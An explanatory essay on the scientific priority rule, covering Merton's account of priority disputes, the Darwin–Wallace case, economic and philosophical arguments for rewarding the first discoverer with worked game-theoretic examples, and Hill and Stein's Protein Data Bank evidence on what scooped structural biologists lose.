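# The priority rule in science and risk-taking in research races

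## What is the priority rule, and what kinds of risk does it bear on?

The priority rule is the convention that credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. A chemist who independently reaches the same result a month later may have worked as hard and measured more carefully, but colleagues will mostly cite her rival. Scientists apply the rule when they write footnotes, award jobs and medals, and name things. They do not always agree on who deserves the credit. English textbooks call the relation between a gas's pressure and volume Boyle's law, while French schoolbooks have long credited Edme Mariotte, who published it more than a decade after Robert Boyle.

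Economists and philosophers have mostly defended the rule, arguing that it gets discoveries made and published sooner. It also gives researchers a reason to hurry. Teams working independently to be first to the same discovery are in a priority race, and scientists say that the winner has scooped the others. The reward scheme is winner-take-all if the first team gets the whole reward and the rest get nothing. Measurements show that a scooped team actually loses much less than the whole reward. The extra reward that the first team gets over the second is called the priority premium. Researchers now race in fields where a mistake can hurt people far from the laboratory, such as infectious disease and artificial intelligence, so the rule's effect on caution matters in practice.

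### Merton's account

Most later work on the rule starts from "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", a 1957 paper by Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. It examined scientists' quarrels over priority. Newton, Leibniz, Descartes, Pascal, Huygens, Laplace and Faraday all fought to establish that they had been first, and historians had tended to pass over these disputes as lapses of character in otherwise admirable people.

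Merton thought that scientists' character explained little about priority disputes. Henry Cavendish and James Watt were retiring men who seldom pressed a claim in ordinary life, yet both had a part in the Water Controversy, the dispute over who first found that water is a compound. Very often the discoverers stayed out of the argument while their friends carried it on. Merton (1970) later pointed out in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* that these bystanders stood to gain almost nothing, so egotism can hardly account for their anger. He took that anger as evidence that somebody had broken a shared norm. This evidence is perhaps weaker than he suggested, because the same paper describes colleagues and fellow nationals starting such fights out of group loyalty, which means they were not quite disinterested. Group loyalty does not so easily explain why modest men like Cavendish and Watt took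 part.

Merton attributed scientists' concern with priority to the values they learn from one another rather than to vanity. The purpose of science is to extend knowledge, and knowledge grows through original contributions, so scientists come to prize originality above almost everything else. When colleagues credit a scientist with a result, they confirm that she has done what a scientist is supposed to do. This recognition includes both symbolic and material rewards from peers, and *The reward system of science* (2017), a review of Merton's framework, describes it as the basis of both scientists' careers and their motives.

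Merton's 1957 paper also uses an argument about property to explain why losing priority is so bitter. The owner of a field can fence it, rent it out or sell it. A scientist who publishes a theorem gives up all of these rights, because anyone may use the theorem without asking or paying. She keeps only the right to have others recognise that she produced it, and she loses that too if someone else is credited with the result.

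Publication came to establish priority because of a bargain struck in the seventeenth century. Natural philosophers often kept their work secret for fear of theft, and Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery" from manuscripts he had lent out. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, offered such authors prompt printing, which gave them a dated public claim to their work. He told Boyle that his papers would be in print within the week and safe from thieves. On Merton's reading, Oldenburg made the fear of theft a reason to publish.

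### Darwin and Wallace

In June 1858, Charles Darwin received an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago. Darwin had been gathering evidence for natural selection for about twenty years and had published none of it. Wallace had reached the same theory independently and had written it up within a week of thinking of it. He asked Darwin to pass the essay on to the geologist Charles Lyell if it seemed good enough.

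In letters to Lyell over the next days, which Merton quotes, Darwin wavers over his claim to priority. He apologises for a "trumpery letter, influenced by trumpery feelings" and promises never to trouble Lyell or their friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, with the subject again. The next day he writes that it seems hard to lose "my priority of many years' standing". A few days later he asks Lyell to waste little time on the affair, and calls it "miserable in me to care at all about priority".

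Lyell and Hooker settled the matter for Darwin by having extracts from his unpublished writings presented with Wallace's essay to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858. Wallace, still in the Malay Archipelago, heard of it afterwards. If Darwin had sent the essay to a journal instead, Wallace would have been first under the current priority rule. Lyell and Hooker gained nothing themselves by preventing this, but they were hardly neutral, since they were friends of Darwin and not of Wallace.

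Fifty years later, Wallace still described himself as the "young man in a hurry" and Darwin as the patient student who wanted a full demonstration. The rule as stated ignores that difference because it assigns credit by date, and a week's work can have the same date as twenty years' work. Scientists did take the difference into account. Darwin published the evidence in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and most of the credit has gone to him ever since. In practice, credit follows the date loosely, and most closely when rival results are hard to tell apart.

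Merton also had an explanation for Darwin's embarrassment. Scientists learn to value both originality and humility, and those who absorb both will want the credit and feel ashamed of wanting it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) offered a rule of thumb that when a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute probably follows within a few dozen pages. Harvey Cushing, for example, called his colleague, the surgeon William Halsted, "indifferent to matters of priority", but about twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by about six years. Merton picked his examples, so they are weak evidence for the rule, but the Darwin letters fit it well.

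### Multiples

Merton called a discovery made independently by more than one person or team a multiple. Some multiples are nearly simultaneous, like Darwin's and Wallace's discovery of natural selection. In others, a scientist rediscovers something that was published years earlier and forgotten. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples. The usual explanation, which Merton shared, is that a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. A scientist who understands this knows that somebody else is probably near the same result, and that each month of delay raises the chance of being beaten to it.

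With his collaborator Elinor Barber, Merton examined 264 multiples in detail. He reported in 1970 how often they had led to intense conflict over priority:

| Period | Share of multiples that were strenuously contested |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1700 (36 cases) | 92% |
| 1700s | 72% |
| 1800–1850 | about the same as in the 1700s |
| 1850–1900 | 59% |
| 1900–1950 | 33% |

The decline is large, but the early figures rest on few cases. The seventeenth-century share may also be too high, because disputes leave letters and pamphlets behind, while undisputed parallel discoveries may leave no record. Merton interpreted the decline as a sign that scientists had learned to expect parallel discoveries and so less often suspected theft. The table doesn't measure racing, and scientists who stopped accusing each other of plagiarism could still have raced as hard as before.

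James Watson's memoir *The Double Helix* (1968) shocked reviewers with its account of the race to find the structure of DNA, including a toast that Watson and Francis Crick drank to the failure of their rival Linus Pauling. Several reviewers blamed modern, crowded, competitive science. Merton was sure that scientists had always raced one another, and he answered with older cases. When lightning killed the physicist Georg Richmann, the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled its general meeting, but Mikhail Lomonosov still asked to present his paper on electricity, "lest it lose novelty". The president called a special meeting for him. The mathematician Norbert Wiener realised that he "must hurry" in potential theory because Georges Bouligand was working on the same problem. They finished in what Wiener called a dead heat. Bouligand had submitted his results to the French Academy in a sealed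 envelope one day before Wiener sent off a short note for publication. The envelope complicates the priority rule because it fixed a date without making anything public.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that appear to have had a single discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog essay that quotes the passage, treats the argument as a way for Merton to promote his brand of sociology, which explains scientific behaviour by the part it plays in a social system. Two years later, Merton himself pointed out a more direct difficulty. A list of multiples contains the people who succeeded but rarely shows how many others tried the same problem and failed, so it can't be used to work out how many competent teams a problem needs before a solution becomes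 likely. He concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that remain "poorly identified". The weaker claim that multiples are common, and that scientists know it, is enough to explain why races exist.

He also denied that the second discovery is wasted. Scientists often overlook a published result until somebody finds it again, and independent repetition helps confirm it, although separate teams have occasionally made the same error. The priority rule rewards the first team and gives the second little for providing these benefits.

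### What the emphasis on originality does to conduct

In his 1957 paper, Merton argued that a community that prizes originality this much will tempt some of its members to achieve it, or appear to, by bad means. His examples ranged from outright fraud, which he thought rare, to plagiarism and false accusations of plagiarism. In 1963 he wrote that a "pathogenic emphasis upon originality" led to secrecy in the early stages of projects, violent disputes, and a stream of premature publications by authors staking a claim. He regarded these as normal responses to a badly integrated institution.

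Newton and Leibniz had a famous priority dispute over the invention of calculus. As president of the Royal Society, Newton appointed a committee to judge the dispute, filled it with his supporters, and directed its work. He also anonymously wrote the preface to the second published report, in which he stated that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

Milder pressure is more common and probably matters more. Scientists are supposed to share results with their peers as soon as possible but also to avoid rushing into print, and the priority rule strengthens the pressure for speed. In a survey of scientists whom the directory *American Men of Science* had starred as leaders in their fields, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity among the motives they reported for their work. These were successful people describing their own motives, so the survey is weak evidence of how far rivalry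 changed what they did. By 1970 Merton was less gloomy and suggested that the culture of science was perhaps no longer as pathogenic as it had been.

The offences he listed are against colleagues or the truth. He said little about danger to people outside science, and discussing that danger requires distinguishing between senses of the word "risk".

### Three things called risk

Project risk is the spread of a project's possible results, including its chance of failing. A fishing skipper faces it when she chooses between inshore waters that always yield a modest catch and distant waters that yield either a full load or nothing.

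Error risk is the chance that a published result is wrong or poorly done. Someone who files a tax return without rechecking the sums takes the same kind of risk.

Harm risk is the chance that research injures people who did not choose to take that risk. A driver who speeds down a street where children play imposes the same kind of risk on them.

A piece of work can carry a high risk of one kind and a low risk of the others. A mathematician who spends six years on a famous conjecture takes a great deal of project risk and endangers nobody. A hasty opinion poll has little project risk because it is certain to produce numbers, but the numbers may be wrong. Researchers who grow a dangerous, well-understood virus by a routine method may be nearly sure of getting a result, and sure that it is correct, while exposing their neighbours to a harm risk the neighbours don't know about. One kind of risk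 can also increase another, as when doctors treat patients on the basis of a false result.

The same reward can raise one kind of risk and lower another. Suppose that only the first team to publish gets any reward. A scientist may then drop a five-year project that is unlikely to succeed and choose a question she can answer within months, which lowers project risk. She may also publish the answer without checking it, which raises error risk. Saying that competition makes science riskier or safer therefore means little without specifying the kind of risk.

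An invented example shows how the priority rule can encourage researchers to risk publishing errors. Two laboratories have the same result, and each can publish now or first spend a month checking it. One unchecked result in ten is wrong and earns nothing, but checking finds and repairs the mistake. The first to publish gets a reward of 100 and the second gets nothing. If both check, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 50. If only one checks, the other is certain to be first and can expect 90, while the one that checks gets nothing. If both skip the check, each can expect 45. Skipping therefore gives a higher expected reward whether the other laboratory checks (90 rather than 50) or skips (45 rather than nothing).

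A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both laboratories to skip the check, although both would be better off if both checked.

The result depends on the size of the priority premium. If the first laboratory got 52 and the second 48, a laboratory would do better by checking whether or not the other did, with 50 against 46.8 if the other checked and 48 against 45 if it did not. So knowing that two teams are racing is not enough to predict how careful they will be.

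An external cost is a cost that a choice imposes on people other than the chooser. A driver who speeds near children saves a minute while they bear most of the danger, so he will speed more than he would if the danger were all his own.

In the invented race, each laboratory had some reason to check its results, because a wrong result earned it nothing. Harm to outsiders may have little or no effect on the laboratory that causes it, unless regulators, courts or colleagues penalize the laboratory. Without such a penalty, a laboratory that saves a month by skimping on safety gets the full benefit of that month. A smaller premium for coming first reduces the benefit, but the laboratory still bears little or none of the harm it risks causing.

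## Why would a society give the credit only to the first?

Merton explained why scientists want credit for coming first, but he said less about why anyone else should want them to have it. He wrote that science would suffer if credit kept going to the wrong people, but Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) objected in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that he left it unclear how. Economists and philosophers have since offered two answers. The effort argument is that the rule makes researchers work hard and publish when nobody can check how hard they are working. The allocation argument is that it spreads researchers sensibly over rival ways of reaching the same goal.

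### The effort argument

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David put forward the effort argument in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and developed it in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). It starts from the fact that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer wants to know what an idea is before paying for it, but then has little reason to pay. Charging for ideas is also wasteful, because one more person can use an idea at almost no cost to anyone else. Patents let inventors charge anyway, and societies accept the waste to get the inventions. Patents work less well for basic research, whose uses nobody can predict, so governments and charities pay for much of it.

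These funders cannot tell from results how hard a researcher is working, because results depend on luck as well as effort. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, notes that an employer can check the minimum, such as whether a scientist turns up at the laboratory and gives her lectures. Beyond that, a funder who paid for effort would have to take researchers' word for how hard they worked.

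Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of making a discovery if she works hard and a 10% chance if she coasts, and she dislikes the extra effort as much as losing 5 units of pay. Under a fixed salary, she does better to coast. If the funder adds a bonus for a discovery, working hard raises her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, so a bonus of more than 25 units makes the effort worthwhile.

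A funder that rewards results could still pay everyone who gets the same result. Barba Navaretti and colleagues give a practical reason for paying only the winner. Once the winner has published, a loser can copy the result and claim to have reached it independently, and outsiders often can't tell how far behind she was. A tennis tournament can pay its runner-up because everyone saw the final. Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders sometimes do learn how close the losers were, especially when the losers are well known. The biologist Peter Medawar, for example, was almost certain that Linus Pauling would soon have found the structure of DNA if Watson and Crick had not. The case for paying only the winner is therefore weaker in fields where laboratories keep dated records or post regular progress reports.

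David's other reason is that repeating a discovery adds little. A second ton of coal is as useful as the first, so a mine owner pays about as much for it. A second paper that exactly repeats the first is worth much less, though David, like Merton, thinks it has some value as a check.

The rule also gives researchers a reason to publish, as Oldenburg's bargain with authors did, because a result kept secret earns no credit. Once a result is published, other scientists can test it and build on it. On this account, priority disputes are useful too, because they help to keep the reward dependable. It matters little to society who makes a discovery, but it matters to the discoverer, who will work for the reward only if she can rely on getting it.

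### How much the rule gets scientists to share

The incentive to publish applies mainly to finished results, because a scientist who publishes half a solution may help a rival to complete it. Bell Laboratories faced a similar problem after its researchers discovered the point-contact transistor in December 1947. It applied for its first patent in February 1948 but kept the device secret for about seven months, until just before two of the inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, published a paper on it. Historians of the industry have estimated that about twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that it was possible.

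David also thinks that races to establish priority discourage cooperation. Researchers are slow to share raw data, and they put too little work into documenting the databases that others rely on. Documentation earns little credit, and a researcher who shares data early can lose her lead.

Philosophers disagree about whether credit alone is enough to make scientists share. Michael Strevens has argued that the norm of sharing rests on a kind of social contract, in which scientists accept an obligation that they might individually prefer to escape. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replied with a game-theoretic model in which scientists who care only about credit share their results in many cases anyway, without a contract or anyone to enforce one. Whether credit is enough depends partly on whether colleagues give it for intermediate steps. Publishing a partial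 result is attractive, even when a rival may use it, if the result earns credit roughly in proportion to its difficulty, but secrecy looks better if all the credit goes to whoever finishes.

### Why scientists also get a salary

If the priority rule were the only source of pay, scientists would bear all the risk. In the invented example, a researcher who depended entirely on the bonus would earn nothing 70% of the time, however hard she worked. People without private means might well refuse such a job. They couldn't easily borrow to get through the bad years, because lenders know that a borrower who no longer bears the cost of failure has less reason to work.

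Universities pay scientists a salary for teaching and reward discoveries with promotions, prizes and esteem. A dean can check whether a lecture took place, so the university can safely pay a fixed amount for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". The salary protects scientists from part of the risk of their research projects, and the rewards for discoveries still give them a reason to work.

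It is less clear how large the bonus should be. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe the standard economic result for one funder and one cautious researcher. If the research is very risky, or the researcher is very averse to risk, the best contract is close to a fixed fee. Otherwise, the researcher should get almost all of the value of what she produces. Much exploratory science is very risky, which suggests that most of a scientist's pay should be fixed. The effort argument therefore supports some reward for coming first, but it does not show that a large bonus is better than a modest one.

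The premise that nobody can see effort also needs qualifying. In a *PLOS Biology* paper, Gross (2024) builds a model on the same premise but concedes that a scientist's bosses and colleagues can see much of what she does. Gross argues that the wider scientific community, which decides how to reward her work, can't. This defence seems right for citations and prizes, but it is less convincing for jobs, where a head of department may know who works hard.

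The argument also covers only effort that shows in a result. Colleagues usually can't tell from a paper whether the laboratory handled a dangerous sample safely, so the argument leaves out the risk of harm.

Dasgupta and David concluded that the norms of open science can't allocate research effort optimally, but serve the long-run growth of knowledge well for the money society is willing to spend. They thought parts of the system were crudely built, and that it could be more fragile than people suppose if public funding fell.

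### The allocation argument

The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised a different problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). It opens with the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the early 1770s, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned it. If they had all responded to the evidence in the same way, they would have switched theories at about the same time. That would have been sensible for each chemist but risky for chemistry as a whole, because evidence can mislead, and if everyone works on the theory that looks best, nobody is left to find out that it is wrong.

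Kitcher suggested that a desire for credit could solve this problem. A scientist who only wants to work on the programme that succeeds joins the one most likely to reach the goal. A scientist who wants credit also considers how crowded that programme is, because she may do better on a less promising one where she would share the credit with fewer people.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) tries to explain why the rule takes the form it does. It treats any scheme for rewarding scientists as a way to distribute resources among research programmes, and asks which scheme would benefit society most. Strevens argued that the priority rule does especially well when successes after the first are worth little. Proving a theorem is a fairly clear case, since a second proof usually adds much less than the first.

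### An example with four researchers

An invented example, not Strevens's own, shows how the argument works. Four researchers share a goal, and two programmes, A and B, might reach it. Each researcher added to a programme raises its chance of success, but by less than the one before.

| Researchers on the programme | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .40 | .20 |
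| 2 | .60 | .32 |
| 3 | .70 | .38 |
| 4 | .75 | .41 |

A programme with no researchers has no chance of success. The programmes succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail. With three researchers on A and one on B, for example, that chance is 1 − (.30 × .80) = .76.

| Researchers on A and B | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
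| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 0 | .75 | .75 |
| 3 and 1 | .90 | .76 |
| 2 and 2 | .92 | .728 |
| 1 and 3 | .78 | .628 |
| 0 and 4 | .41 | .41 |

If every success is equally valuable, society should want two researchers on each programme. If only the first success matters, a second is wasted, so the best split is three researchers on A, which is more likely to succeed, and one on B in case A fails.

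Researchers choose which programme to join, and the reward scheme determines their choices. Suppose the first programme to succeed earns one unit of credit, and that if both succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. Each researcher's reward is the amount her presence adds to her programme's expected credit.

With three researchers on A and one on B, each researcher on A adds .10 to its chance of success. There is a .20 chance that B succeeds too, in which case A comes first only half the time, so she expects .10 × .90 = .09. If she moved to B, she would add .12 to its chance, but A would still have a .60 chance of succeeding, so she would expect .12 × .70 = .084. She therefore stays on A. The researcher on B expects .20 × .65 = .13 and would expect only .05 as the fourth member of A, so she stays too. This is the only split that is a Nash equilibrium.

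If the community instead rewarded every success, not just the first, the same calculation would lead to two researchers on each programme. The chance of at least one success would then be .728 rather than .76. So the priority rule does better here if later successes are worthless, and slightly worse if they are worth as much as the first.

How the members of the winning programme divide the credit also matters. Kitcher considered equal shares, and Strevens objected that they encourage free riding. The example supports his objection. If all four researchers are on A, each expects a quarter of .75, or about .19. The fourth adds only .05 to A's chance of success, but she would expect just .13 on B, so she stays on A, where most of her expected credit comes from the other three's work. With equal shares, then, all four go to A, and the chance of success is .75.

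Equal shares do spread researchers out once a programme gets crowded. If seven researchers worked on A and A's chance of success stayed at .75, each would expect about .11, and one of them would do better by moving to B for .125. Kitcher's idea works in that case, but only after A has more people than it can use.

The differences between these outcomes are small, partly because of the numbers chosen. Sending everybody to A is only one percentage point worse than the best split. The example shows that a reward for coming first can steer people towards a good division of labour, but not how much real science gains from that.

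### What researchers would have to know

In the example, every researcher knows each programme's odds and how many people are working on it. Real researchers know neither with any precision.

Suppose that all four think B's chances are a tenth better than they are. They would then put B's chance of success at .22 with one researcher and .352 with two. One of the three on A would now expect more from moving to B than from staying (.092 against .089), and that move would lower the true chance of at least one success to .728. Underestimating B does less damage here. Even if they all thought B's chances were half what they are, one researcher would still choose it.

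The chance of success also falls when researchers don't know where the others are working. Suppose each researcher goes to A with a chance of three in four, without seeing what the others do. They end up with three on A and one on B only about 42% of the time. Averaged over all the ways they could divide, the chance of at least one success is about .743, lower than if everybody had gone to A.

These are small invented cases, but simulations point the same way. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. The rule may still divide labour well, but its success in the original models is little evidence of how it performs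 when researchers are guessing.

In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself investigates ways the rule might fall short of the ideal, in which scientists explore promising new ideas, ignore hopeless ones, and stop joining fashionable programmes that already have too many people. Dasgupta and the economist Eric Maskin had also found, in a model of competing research teams, that the teams choose a less varied set of projects than society would want.

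Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect who works on what, so a good division of labour does not come from an invisible hand alone. This seems right, and it makes the priority rule harder to judge. A funding agency that sets money aside for neglected approaches may keep a researcher on B regardless of the priority rule. If science does spread its people well, the agency may be part of the reason.

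### Effort and entry

The effort argument holds that researchers work harder when there is a prize for coming first, but the four-researcher example assumes that each person does a fixed amount of work and chooses only where to do it. If the prize also makes people work faster or skip checks, the chances in the table would change with the reward scheme, and comparing splits would no longer be enough to show which scheme is best.

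The example also assumes a fixed number of researchers. Suppose the researcher on B could instead work on an unrelated question, where her work would be worth .10 to society and earn her .10 in credit. By staying on B she raises the chance of reaching the shared goal from .70 to .76, so society would gain .04 if she left. She stays because she expects .13 in credit on B. But .07 of that would otherwise have gone to A, since she is first half the time when both programmes succeed, and this transfer of credit does nothing for society. The priority rule can therefore draw too many people into a race, even when it divides them well between the programmes.

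### What a second discovery is worth

The allocation argument depends most heavily on the claim that a second success adds little, though it can add something. In the example, the split of three and one is best as long as the second success is worth less than about 62% of the first. Above that, two and two is better.

Second discoveries are worth more if the first ones are often wrong. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that Strevens's defence relies on strong, unstated assumptions about whether findings replicate, meaning whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat the work. He questions these assumptions with evidence from studies of science itself.

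As a rough check, suppose that some reported successes in the example are false, and that society benefits if at least one programme reports a true one. Three and one is still the best split unless more than about 62% of reported successes are false. The division of labour therefore looks fairly safe from error, but this assumes that somebody eventually finds out which results are true, and the priority rule barely rewards that work.

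Programmes may also differ in what they produce along the way. Two groups seeking a cure for the same disease may learn different things, one about the immune system and the other about how cells repair themselves. Each group's work is then valuable even if the group finishes second or never finishes. The models count only the shared goal, so they undervalue such programmes.

In the example, the runner-up gets nothing. If the programme that finished second earned more than about 23% of the winner's credit, one of the researchers on A would do better by moving to B. That would split the researchers two and two, and the chance of at least one success would fall from .76 to .728. Giving the runner-up that much credit would therefore weaken the advantage claimed for the priority rule in allocating researchers, at least where later successes are worth little.

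## How much does a scientist lose by coming second?

Models of research races have usually assumed that the winner takes everything, and for a long time economists had little evidence of how much scientists actually gain by coming first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured this gain in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

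### How the Protein Data Bank reveals races

Scientists who came second are hard to identify. Many scooped teams give up and publish nothing, so a search of published papers misses the worst losses. Even when both teams publish, it can be hard to tell whether they had the same result. For example, two economists who study how a higher minimum wage affects employment may use different data and methods, and the first paper does not necessarily make the second less valuable.

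Structural biologists' results are easier to compare. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To find the shape, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires x-rays at them and builds a model from the resulting pattern. This can take months or years. A protein's shape has only one right answer, so two teams that solve the same protein write very similar papers.

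Both teams also leave a record in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Journals require authors to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive keeps each deposit confidential, even from the journal's editors and reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year, so a team that gives up after depositing still shows up in the data.

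Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both had deposited structures of the same or a closely related protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won. The losing team had finished its own structure without seeing the winner's and would probably have had priority if the winner had not existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

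In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its x-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out in June, and its paper appeared in *Science*. Leiden's structure came out in August, and its paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39, although the Leiden scientists wrote that the two structures were "essentially identical".

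### Did the better team win?

The gap between winners and losers measures the priority premium only if the winners were not better scientists to begin with. Hill and Stein argue that the order of finish was highly unpredictable, because the teams usually did not know about each other and the timing of the last few months depended on editors and reviewers.

The data mostly support this. The winners' and losers' structures were almost equal on two standard measures of quality. But 28% of winners came from a top-50 university, against 22% of losers, and Asian teams lost more often than they won. Based on their earlier records, winners could have expected about 6% more citations than losers whatever the result of the race.

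So the order was not quite random. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' records, the estimated citation loss fell from 24.5% to 20.8%. The adjustment can't cover differences missing from the data, but they calculate in the online appendix to *Scooped!* (2024) that these would have to be about 16 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole gap.

Another problem probably makes the estimate too small. Hill and Stein had publication dates for both papers in 99 races, and the structure released first belonged to the paper published first in only 83% of them. If colleagues go by publication date, some of the scientists counted as losers actually won. If the penalty were the same in every race, correcting for this would raise the citation loss to a little over 30%. But such errors are most likely in close races, where the penalty is smallest, so the right correction is probably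 much smaller.

### The size of the loss

| Outcome | Winning projects | Scooped projects (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32.0% | 25.8% |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| Among the year's 10% most cited | 14.9% | 11.3% |

Scooped projects are 2.6 percentage points less likely to reach publication, nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and 24% less likely to become highly cited. They get 21% fewer citations, with a margin of error from about 12% to 30%. The scooped paper receives 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

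Here the runner-up gets 79% of the winner's citations, which is far from winner-take-all. In the invented example with four researchers, the priority rule lost its advantage in allocating them once the runner-up got more than about 23% of the winner's credit. Citations are only one kind of credit, and other numbers in the example would have given another threshold, but the gap between 23% and 79% is wide enough to weaken any defence of the rule that needs the runner-up to get almost nothing. The effort argument is less affected, because it needs only some extra reward for coming first.

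### Editors and delays

Most of the citation loss comes from the journal in which the losing paper appears. When both teams published in ranked journals, the scooped paper received about 16% fewer citations, but the gap fell to 4% when Hill and Stein controlled for the journal.

Editors of the best journals seem much less willing to publish scooped papers. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* published some, but 90% of these were already under review when the rival structure came out, and more than half had already been accepted. One publisher offered to share its dates only anonymously because it worried about public evidence that it prints scooped papers.

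The loss also depends on the length of the delay. In Hill and Stein's figures, losing papers that came out within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost around half. *Creating a smoother path to scientific publication*, an advice article for authors, claims that a second paper often earns as many citations if it follows within weeks or months. The figures support that for a gap of a few weeks but not for eight months.

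This pattern fits the argument that outsiders can't tell whether a late finisher copied the winner. Nobody is likely to suspect a team that publishes three weeks later, but eight months would be long enough to copy. The delay may not be the only cause, though, because weaker teams may take longer and some teams choose to hold their papers back.

### Teams scooped before they finished

The 21% figure covers only teams that had already deposited a structure. Hill and Stein also examined 1,778 teams that had collected their x-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out, and so could still change their plans.

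Most of the teams that carried on slowed down. Their maturation time was 1.4 years longer than that of teams scooped after depositing. They put more structures into each paper and wrote more about what the protein does. They also more often used a technique that works from an existing similar structure, which suggests they learned from the winner. Even so, their papers received 28% fewer citations than the winners' papers.

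This sample leaves out teams that abandoned their projects at this stage, because they never deposited anything. The average loss from being scooped halfway through a project is therefore probably larger than 28%, but the data can't show how much larger.

### What happens to careers

Hill and Stein followed the scientists for five years after each race, excluding the contested paper. Scooped scientists were 6% less likely than winners to publish another structure from the archive, and 2% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences or medicine. Hill and Stein found no reliable difference in the number of papers, but the scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations.

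Novices, whom Hill and Stein define as scientists within about seven years of their first publication, lost 34% of their later citations after being scooped, compared with 16% for veterans. About 41% of scooped novices published anything in the next five years, against 47% of novices on winning teams. Some of the citation loss probably comes from people who left research, since they count as having no later citations.

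After ten years, in a smaller sample, the citation gap for all scientists was about 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scooped novices were still less likely to have published another structure. Most established scientists can apparently recover from losing a race, but a loss may affect whether a novice stays in the field.

### Famous and unknown laboratories

The loss also depends on who the winner is. Hill and Stein divided laboratories into high and low reputation, based on the citations their records predicted. In races between laboratories of similar reputation, the winner received about 55% of the citations to the two papers. A high-reputation laboratory that beat a low-reputation one received 65%, while a low-reputation laboratory that beat a high-reputation one received only 46%.

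They explain this with a model of a reader who can't judge a paper's quality exactly. Her estimate is λs + (1 − λ)α, where s is her own impression of the paper, α is the average quality she expects from that laboratory, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much she trusts her impression. She cites the first paper if her estimate of its quality, plus a bonus for priority, is at least as high as her estimate of the second. If the laboratories are equally well known, the bonus gives the winner its only advantage. If the winner is less well known, its lower α reduces that advantage and may outweigh it.

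The measured shares fit this account well. Coming first raises a laboratory's share from 50% to 55%, and having the better reputation adds another 10 points. A winner with the weaker reputation loses 10 points instead, leaving 45%, close to the measured 46%. In these races, a difference in reputation moved about twice as much credit as the order of finish.

The Matthew effect is Merton's name for the tendency of credit to go to people who already have it. Hill and Stein found little difference in the quality of the competing structures, which suggests that better work does not explain the better-known laboratories' extra citations. But they could not measure everything that might make a paper more useful, such as how clearly it was written.

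### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists what they thought they would lose by being scooped. In 2019 they emailed 8,984 authors whose papers were linked to the archive, and 822 replied. The respondents imagined that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*.

| | Survey answers | All projects | Projects most like the survey's |
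| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance that the scooped paper is published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the survey respondents imagined being scooped early on an unusually good project. It covers races in which at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser had only recently deposited its structure. The respondents were still much too pessimistic. Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the citations lost gives an expected loss of about 16% in the survey and about 1% in the comparable projects.

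Some of this gap may come from how respondents understood the question. They may have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive does not record, or of projects they abandoned halfway. Only 9% of those invited replied, and scientists who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply.

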